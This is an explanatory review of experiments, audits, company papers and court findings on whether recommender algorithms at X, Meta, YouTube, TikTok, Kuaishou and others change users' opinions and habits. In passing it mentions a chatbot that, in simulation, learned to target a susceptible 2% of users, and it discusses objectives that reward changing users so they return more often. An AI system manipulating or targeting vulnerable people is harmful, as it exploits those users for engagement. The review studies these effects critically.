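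The two experiments conflict much less than their headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues turned an algorithm off for people who were used to it and detected no effect on their opinions. The same change on X also had no detectable effect. The political shift on X appeared only when people turned the algorithm on, and the Meta experiment had no equivalent group. Both studies measured polarisation and found no change.

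The Meta experiment is therefore mainly evidence about one remedy, changing people's feeds. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), a commentary on this and three related studies, concludes that they show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation this way. But an algorithm could have shaped people's views for years even if removing it for a few months did not reverse the effect. Effects may also differ between platforms, since X is unusually political. Of the claims involved in manipulation, the Meta experiment supports only part of one, that the algorithmic feed raised engagement. It provides no evidence that the feed did so by changing users.

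Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made recommendations more one-sided on a website they built to look like YouTube. This gave them complete control over the recommendations, but they were not testing the live service. They filled the site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, linked by recommendations collected from YouTube. In three of their four experiments, people watched a first video and then picked each of the next ones from a list of four, watching up to five videos in total. Some people got balanced lists, with two videos from each political side, while others got slanted lists, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and one from the other side.

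Averaged over the three experiments, slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points compared with balanced lists, and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. People picking at random would have shown a difference of about 12 points, so the mix of videos on offer could account for most or all of the effect.

Opinions barely changed in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of between 0.02 and 0.04. An effect of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. Only two effects on policy opinions were statistically significant, at 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage.

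The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. People watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The sequence that grew more extreme had no detectable extra effect. Moderates did shift slightly towards whichever side their videos supported, so the survey could detect persuasion.

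The four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, make it unlikely that one session of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers. But sessions averaged only 23 minutes and ended after five videos, so people could not gradually build up a list of followed accounts as they did on X. The recommendations also did not use anyone's viewing history. The experiments could not detect an effect confined to a very small group, such as the susceptible 2% of users that a chatbot learned to target in simulation.

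Liu and colleagues' results therefore offer little evidence that recommendations changed users' opinions. The effect on engagement was also inconsistent. In one experiment, slanted lists lengthened sessions by 7.3 minutes for moderates who had started with a liberal video. In another, they shortened sessions by 4.9 minutes for moderates who had started with a conservative video. The researchers set the slant by hand, so the study cannot show what a recommender would learn to do.

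### New podcast listeners on Spotify

Views on gun control may be unusually hard to change. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) describes a 2019 Spotify experiment on people with much less settled habits, namely subscribers who had never played a podcast on the app. Over two weeks, Spotify showed about 850,000 of them a shelf of ten podcast suggestions. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. The other saw suggestions from a neural network that predicted their interests from their music listening and demographic details.

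The personalised suggestions increased the average number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Almost all of this increase came from new listeners, since the number of people who played any podcast rose by 36%. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts. A company that looked only at average streams could have wrongly concluded that each person was listening more.

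People in the personalised group also listened to a narrower range of podcasts. The researchers measured diversity with Shannon entropy, which is 0 for someone who plays only one category and about 0.69 for someone who divides her streams equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group, and a measure of how much listeners differed from each other was 6% higher. We would expect this pattern if one person heard mostly true crime and another mostly comedy, when both would otherwise have sampled the same popular shows.

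Personalisation attracted people who would otherwise have ignored podcasts, which could explain part of the difference in diversity. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and found that the range of what they listened to narrowed too. This estimate assumes that age, gender and length of membership capture the relevant differences between these people and the newcomers.

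Streams from other parts of the app, such as search and the user's library, also rose by 10.5% and became slightly less diverse. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own. But the same result would appear if users discovered a show on the shelf and later played the next episode from their library, without any change in their tastes.

After the test, the differences between the groups quickly shrank and in some cases disappeared. This comparison of formerly different groups resembles a post-period test. Spotify had removed the shelf for a few weeks, then brought it back in a less prominent position, so both groups saw fewer podcast suggestions, which may partly explain why the differences shrank. Holtz and colleagues conclude that brief exposure did not affect long-term listening.

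The experiment shows that a recommender changed what people played and raised engagement while it was running. It provides little evidence that the users changed in a lasting way. Spotify generated both sets of suggestions in advance and did not update them, so the recommender could not learn from people's responses during the test.

### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night viewing

The effects of a temporary change may last longer when the recommender keeps learning from what people do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied an eight-day campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the company raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's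 feed.

The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were assigned the boost with 100,000 who were not. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.2% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for another six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

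Luo and colleagues believe the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them videos of celebrities, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign showed these users a celebrity, and retraining on their reactions then changed what they saw. The researchers call this forced exploration.

In the eight weeks after the boost ended, the share of recommendations for games was 3.9% higher in the boosted group than in the control group, the share for anime was 2.5% higher, and the share for books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain most. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't rank, did not change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

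But a change in users' habits could also have changed their recommendations. If the campaign made some people stay up later, and the feed shows more games at night, they would have seen more games. People also watched a larger share of the videos recommended to them in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but it could also mean that users had become more willing to watch. Their analysis treats each user's days as separate observations, which makes small changes in the feed look more certain than they are.

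The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Only 18.5% of users in the boosted group received one of the videos, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the videos caused the whole difference, receiving one raised late-night use by 93% among the users the boost reached. That seems a large effect for a clip usually under 30 seconds long, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The researchers also expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

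Random assignment supports the claim that the campaign changed people's later behaviour and raised engagement, whether through new habits or better recommendations. If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, retraining on people's responses helped to sustain the increase. This experiment would then come closer than the others to showing a recommender learning from its effects on users, although the recommender would have learned what they already liked, not how to change them. To separate habit from retraining, the company could have stopped updating the recommender for a random half of the boosted users and a matching half of the control group. If the extra late-night viewing had persisted without updates, something other than retraining must have sustained it.

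## Audits of what live feeds amplify

Most audits of live platforms compare the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and some add a survey of whether people wanted to see what they were shown.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, express the comparison as an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share of posts in algorithmic feed ÷ share in chronological feed − 1) × 100%

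If 6% of posts in the algorithmic feed are toxic, compared with 5% in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed amplifies toxic posts by 20%. The figure would also be 20% if the shares were 60% and 50%, so it doesn't measure how much toxic material users see. On X, it also combines the effect of ranking with the effect of a larger pool of posts, since only the algorithmic feed draws on accounts the user doesn't follow.

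### Real users and automated accounts

Researchers can use a browser extension to copy the feeds of people who agree to take part. European data protection law also lets users request their own records from a platform, which they can then donate to researchers. Both methods capture real behaviour, but Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, point out that donated records don't allow controlled tests, such as rerunning a volunteer's year with different clicks to see how the feed changes.

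Automated accounts, often called sock puppets, give auditors that control. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used a program that opened YouTube's French news page in a browser with no history and let autoplay choose the next four videos. The program ran 180 sessions a day during the 2022 presidential campaign. This design shows which videos autoplay selects for a passive viewer with no history, but most viewers have a history and make choices.

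Morosini and colleagues made their accounts less passive by using a language model to choose their actions. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the US election of November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, with a political outlook and demographic details, and the model could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts were all more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas, but it did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall.

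Every copy of a persona followed the same instructions, so Morosini and colleagues could also test the effect of changing only the age, gender or location visible to X. On average, these changes made little difference to the feed. Some personas showed effects, but in different directions, and there were only about twice as many significant effects as expected by chance.

### Tweets that people did not want

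In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American users of Twitter (now X) whether they were glad to have seen particular tweets, which an audit using automated accounts can't measure. In February 2023, a browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking had chosen for each person, covering the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order.

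| Users' judgements | Engagement ranking minus chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
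| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If judgements of anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement ranking would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. The engagement-ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents, but they increased happiness as well as anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had predicted that a ranking tuned to keep users coming back would leave them happier and less angry. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed.

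The engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed at choosing tweets that people said they wanted, but worse at choosing political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. Their answers aren't necessarily the better guide, because people may tell researchers what they think sounds respectable.

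Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by these answers. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking.

But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A conservative would see fewer attacks on conservatives and about as many on liberals. Compared with the engagement ranking, the new ranking also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided. These results come from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which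 the engagement ranking had selected, so they may understate how many civil tweets from opponents people would accept.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set sliders for the values they wanted in their own X feeds. Across 188 feeds, the order based on these settings had an average correlation of 0.06 with X's order. On the measure they used, the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

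### Posts that clash with people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with what they care about in life, not with their opinion of each post. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected both of their feeds. They also completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and achievement. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

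Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from accounts that each person followed, which removes the effect of the larger pool. Among these posts, X's ranking favoured those that expressed respect for rules, security and tradition, and disfavoured those about caring, dependability and nature. They then calculated the correlation between the order of each person's values and the order in which X amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

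| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

For all participants together, the correlation between their values and those that X amplified was weakly negative, at −0.150. Posts from the accounts they followed broadly matched their values, with a correlation of 0.302, and X somewhat favoured the posts in that pool that matched less well. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that people's feeds were the opposite of what they valued. In a second study, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. This is good evidence that what X amplified clashed with Democrats' values, but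 the correlation for Republicans is close to zero and its direction is uncertain.

X could produce this gap without treating the parties differently. If Democrats in the sample ranked caring for everyone higher and tradition lower than Republicans did, a single ranking that favours tradition and disfavours caring would match Democrats' values less well.

### The proposed loop through replies

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the clash. A user sees a post that offends her values and replies to object. The ranking model then predicts that she is more likely to reply to similar posts. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a 1% chance of an angry reply could add as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. She therefore sees more of these posts and replies to some of them too.

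The correlations fit this explanation, because people mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, while Democrats' replies went slightly the other way. But the analysis of people's own behaviour included only about 65 replies, or 6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 participants. Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs a causal test with far more data.

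Coverage of the study claimed more than this. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's correlations for likes and reposts, which made up 93% of engagement, are in the opposite direction. The Stanford article also describes the participants as randomly selected, although the researchers used quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) opens by presenting the loop as a finding. Neither article gives the size of the correlations.

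X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger). Bier wrote that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier also said that in July 2026 X multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

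Bier's admission is better evidence than 65 replies could be that angry replies led to more provocative posts. Outsiders could check the claimed improvement by repeating the audit. If replies were the main reason for the clash, the repeat should find that the negative correlation for Democrats has weakened or disappeared.

The loop can operate without changing users. A user who objects to a post in October might also have objected in January if X had shown it to her then. An audit that records her feed once cannot show whether she has become angrier. A myopic model is enough to start the loop.

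### Viewers' choices and YouTube's pull

If someone who watches far-right videos gets far-right recommendations, the recommender may be influencing what she watches or responding to what she already prefers. Sharma and colleagues faced the same problem with shoppers who would have looked for a hat without a recommendation. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed it in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real people.

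The researchers took sequences of 120 videos from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded. Four accounts watched the first 60 videos of one person's sequence, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the 60 videos that the person had actually watched next. The other three followed the recommender, each by a different rule. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random homepage video. The researchers repeated this for 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right channels.

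The accounts that followed the recommender ended up with videos that were less partisan than those of the account that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched mainly centrist videos, but it grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Twenty more far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where videos typically differ from the average by 0.08. The accounts that followed the recommender also didn't become more extreme over time.

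In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching a centrist person's videos. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they took longer to disappear when the far-right history was longer.

These results are strong evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing viewers towards the far right in early 2023. They don't cover the period before 2019, when YouTube changed the recommender to reduce borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and each account began with an empty history, so YouTube had less data on it than on a long-standing viewer.

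A deeper problem with treating the gap as a measure of the user's own preference is that earlier recommendations may have helped form the real viewer's tastes. Her 120 videos also probably included some that YouTube had recommended. If YouTube had turned her into a far-right viewer two years before, she would now choose more extreme videos than it offered, and the method would attribute the whole difference to her. The experiment separates her current choices from the recommender's current influence, but it can't show what shaped those choices.

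### Conflicting audits of TikTok

On TikTok, most viewing starts from a feed that the recommender fills, so users' own choices explain less of what they see. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 automated accounts during the campaign, each for a week. Most first watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then watched what TikTok recommended.

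Accounts with a Republican history got about 11.5% more videos that suited their side than accounts with a Democratic history. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts. Attacks accounted for most of this difference. 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts attacked Democrats, while 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts attacked Republicans.

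Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied on public engagement metrics such as likes, comments and views. None of these metrics explained the full skew, but TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders can't see. The starting videos also differed by party, because eight of the twelve Democratic sources were office-holders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators. They therefore do not claim to know the cause of the skew.

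In a later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found something different. They ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Four of them liked left-wing and right-wing videos equally, but TikTok showed them mostly left-wing ones. On a scale from −1 (all left-wing) to 1 (all right-wing), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. The researchers think events in the United States at the time may partly explain this.

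Other accounts began with an interest in one contested topic and also liked cooking videos whenever these appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for US politics saw 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for the flat-earth theory, 126 for vaccines and 6 for climate change. Cooking eventually dominated every group's feed except the political one. A warning about "rabbit holes" based on the political accounts would have been wrong for the climate accounts.

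The two audits differ in too many ways to show that TikTok's ranking reversed direction. Ibrahim and colleagues used the phone app during an election campaign, with accounts that only watched videos. Pecher and colleagues used the website a year later, with only four accounts, which also liked and bookmarked videos.

Mosnar and colleagues show how much such details matter. They spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits and got substantially different results. Following a creator had been the strongest signal in one of the original studies, but it now seemed to have no effect on the website, even for ordinary users. Records they requested from TikTok suggested that the recommender might also have ignored some of their accounts' likes. Measuring personalisation differently was enough to reverse some conclusions.

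Researchers have studied Instagram much less. *You See It, They Don't* (2026) tested four new accounts that each followed politicians from one party and did nothing else. The suggested posts soon came mostly from that party's side. This shows that Instagram can sort people by politics from their follows alone, but four accounts are too few to show how strongly it does so for most users.

### A baseline that the algorithm has already shaped

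Because a script or prompt fixes what automated accounts like, they are useful for studying how a recommender responds to people, but they cannot show how people change in response to the recommender. When cooking videos came to dominate the feeds in the audit by Pecher and colleagues, the accounts had the same interests on the last day as on the first, and only TikTok's estimate of those interests had changed.

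An algorithm can also shift the baseline by changing whom real users follow. Suppose 30% of the posts in a woman's algorithmic feed are partisan, compared with 15% in her chronological feed, so the amplification ratio is 100%. Over the next year she follows several activists whom the algorithm showed her, and the partisan share of her chronological feed rises to 25%. If the algorithmic feed stays at 30%, the ratio falls to 20%. An auditor would report that amplification had dropped by four fifths, although she now sees more partisan posts across the two feeds and the algorithm led her to them.

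The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that an algorithmic feed can change whom people follow, since those who switched to it went on to follow more conservative accounts. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm could also have influenced whom the users in their study followed, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds. Comparing the two feeds therefore probably understates an algorithm's total influence on what long-standing users see.

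To detect such a shift, auditors would have to follow the same people for months, record how they discovered each account they follow, and repeat the survey of their values. Auditors would also need to compare them with a similar group that had a different feed.

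## What company papers, internal documents and legal proceedings show

Outside researchers can record what a feed shows, but they usually have to guess what the company optimises it for. Engineers at several companies have published the objectives of their recommender systems, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed some of what staff knew about the systems' effects.

### YouTube's horizon of a few hours

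*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender that YouTube trained by reinforcement learning. It was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked its choices before users saw them. A recommendation received no reward if the user didn't click on it. Otherwise, its reward was based on the user's activity over 4 to 10 hours. Training could therefore reward a video for starting an evening of viewing, but not for effects that took longer to appear, such as a taste that developed over a month.

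The training method further limited how far ahead the system could plan. YouTube trained it on logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, so the engineers had to correct for the difference between the old choices and the new ones. If the new policy would pick a video with probability 0.02 and the old ones had picked it with probability 0.01, that record counted double. An exact correction would also multiply by the corresponding ratio for every later recommendation, but such products vary so much that training becomes unreliable, so Chen and colleagues left the later ratios out. The system therefore learned what to show now as if the old recommenders would make every later choice. It would have had trouble finding a plan that needs several unusual recommendations in a row, although each retraining on newer logs could have added one.

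In a live test, a change that took account of showing several videos at once increased watch time by 0.85%. Both versions had the same reward, so this isn't evidence that long horizons increase watch time. In another test, people watched 0.53% more videos, with no significant change in total watch time. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, but they could also have been watching shorter videos or giving up on them sooner.

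### Kuaishou and the time until users return

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou looked much further ahead. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a system that the company trained to bring people back sooner. If T₁ is the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next, T₂ is the following gap, and so on, the policy tries to minimise

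T₁ + 0.95T₂ + 0.95²T₃ + …

A gap between visits that comes 14 visits later still counts about half as much as the first one. For someone who opens the app three times a day, that is nearly five days later. The policy was also rewarded for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares.

Models separate from the policy predict eight responses to each video, including a like, a comment and a long view. The policy gives each prediction a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. This ranking formula is like those of other feeds, except that an algorithm sets new weights for each person and each request.

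This objective directly rewards changing users so that they return more often. If political quarrels made a man check the app every hour, the policy would score better by giving comments more weight for people like him. It would also score better by showing him more useful cooking lessons. Cai and colleagues don't report which weights the policy learned for which users, so we can't tell how it brought people back.

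In a live test, Kuaishou compared the system with a standard automatic search for good weights. After 100 days, people were opening the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was up 0.2%. The advantage had grown slowly for 80 days, then sharply for the last 20. Either continued improvement in the policy or changes in users' habits could explain this pattern.

The live test also can't show whether the long horizon mattered, because the two methods differed in other ways. Cai and colleagues varied the horizon alone in a simulator built from user logs, where counting future visits cut the average time to return from 2.00 days to 1.96.

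### Retention in the systems of 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning doesn't always optimise a recommender for long-term reward. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that OneRec, a newer Kuaishou system, and OxygenREC use it mainly to train the recommender to pick items that a scoring model rates highly. Their own music recommender maximises the total reward over a listening session and restores some of the correction terms that YouTube left out. It can also simulate a listener's future responses before it chooses a song. They tested it on logged data, not on live users.

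Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins, wants users to keep returning, but return visits are too rare and delayed to make good training data. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how the company instead rewards recommendations for behaviour that tends to precede return visits. It raises a recommendation's reward for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, and lowers it if the user opens a pin and abandons it almost at once. Pinterest also doubles the weight of training examples in which people engage with something unlike their usual interests.

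Pinterest says this last reward is meant to broaden what people use the platform for, because the company expects users with more interests to stay. The reward makes the jazz listener's case a training objective. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18%, but the test doesn't show whether people acquired new interests or were shown things they would already have liked.

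The penalty for abandoned pins shows how engineers can select for long-term effects without the ranking model having to predict them. The first version improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement showed falling engagement and retention among less active users. Engineers then shortened the cut-off for these users from one second to half a second and relaunched the penalty.

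Kuaishou also judges more routine changes by whether people return. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a new way to choose among about 70 possible lists of videos raised time in the app by 0.351% and a measure of seven-day retention by 0.048% in a week-long test. *ConAlign* (2026) reports another Kuaishou test, in which daily users rose by 0.069% when recommendations became more diverse. The paper attributes this to people's existing interests, which biased training had hidden.

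In late 2025, the job-matching service Wantedly Visit tried a different way to keep people. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes how it moved job-seekers up recruiters' rankings if they seemed likely to leave the service. A company can try to keep people by giving them what they came for, so a retention objective isn't proof of manipulation.

### X's published code

X released new ranking code on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code uses a design taken from the language model Grok-1, and Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks. X published another version on 15 May. The code still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses, with no term for what the user will do next week.

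Twitter's code from 2023 shows how much such weights can differ. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a report counted for about −369 and a reply that the post's author engaged with for +75. A 1% chance of a report therefore cancelled out roughly a 5% chance of such a reply. But published weights go out of date quickly. Twitter had already changed the 2023 figures once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm*.

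In the 2026 release, X also published a small demonstration model but withheld the parameters of the one that runs the feed, according to an anonymous analysis, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026). Outsiders can infer an incentive from the formula, but they can't use the code to check how the live model responds to it.

The companies' published objectives look ahead by very different amounts:

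| System | What training or ranking rewards | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2026 | Predicted responses to a post | The current post |
| Pinterest, 2026 | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | The rest of the session |
| YouTube, 2018 | Activity such as clicks and watch time | 4 to 10 hours |
| Kuaishou, 2023 | Shorter gaps between visits, plus immediate engagement | Many visits |

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

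In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) published the points used in this ranking. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or reshare was worth 30. Four substantial comments therefore scored more than 100 likes, even if the commenters were insulting each other.

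Facebook presented the ranking change as good for users' well-being. Internal documents show that staff were also worried about a fall in comments and other engagement during 2017. Staff later warned that the new ranking was having unhealthy effects on political and news content. One Polish party told Facebook that the change had led it to move from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. This is the party's own account of its motives, but it is direct evidence that people who supply content adapt to the ranking.

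The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists had found by 2019 that posts which drew angry emoji reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company reduced the weight of emoji reactions in stages and set the weight of anger to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

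Facebook's formula rewarded a myopic policy for favouring posts that made people angry, but removing that reward seems not to have reduced overall activity. The policy may have been maximising points that had little value even to Facebook.

Another decision did involve a conflict with the metric. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the model predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020. But according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other content if it would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that these had been growing since long before the company existed.

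### What TikTok and Instagram staff recorded

In 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok in which the blacked-out passages were still readable. According to *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, NPR, 2024), the complaint quotes an employee who followed several accounts that posted sad content and, after 20 minutes, ended up in what the employee called a "negative" filter bubble. The complaint also alleges that TikTok altered its algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive.

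TikTok said the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context. The first passage describes one person's test, so it is weak evidence about typical users, but it suggests that staff knew how quickly the feed could fill with distressing videos. The second, if true, describes an editorial choice that people made and applied through a ranking model.

*Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes an internal Meta study that compared teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram with other teenagers. Content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what the first group saw and 3.3% of what the others saw. The researchers wrote that they could not establish whether the feed made some of these teenagers feel worse or responded to an existing worry. Meta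 said the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

### A verdict under appeal and three preliminary findings

Courts and regulators have mostly examined the design of apps as a whole, or features such as endless scrolling. Only one of these four findings is mainly about ranking:

| Proceeding | What the finding concerns | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, against Meta and YouTube, 2026 | Platform design and harm to one user | Verdict; both companies appealed |
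| European Commission, TikTok, February 2026 | Addictive design, including infinite scroll | Preliminary finding |
| European Commission, Facebook and Instagram, July 2026 | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll | Preliminary finding |
| European Commission, TikTok, November 2026 | The ranking of the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |

In the Los Angeles case, a young woman said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The jury concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge let the $6 million verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July 2026 and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict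 over users' social media addiction* (2026). Neither the sum nor the general finding shows how much of the harm came from ranking and how much from features such as notifications.

The European cases fall under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February, the Commission argued that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July, the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

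In the November case, by contrast, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), adds that the system treats repeated watching or liking of such videos as a positive sign of interest. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026) reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

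TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission says the company failed to analyse them properly or adopt adequate safeguards. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok can still contest the evidence before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

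The Commission's accusation would also apply to a myopic model, which predicts only the next view, because such a model would also show more sad videos to someone who lingers on them. The Commission could therefore win its case without showing that the feed made anyone sadder in order to keep them watching.

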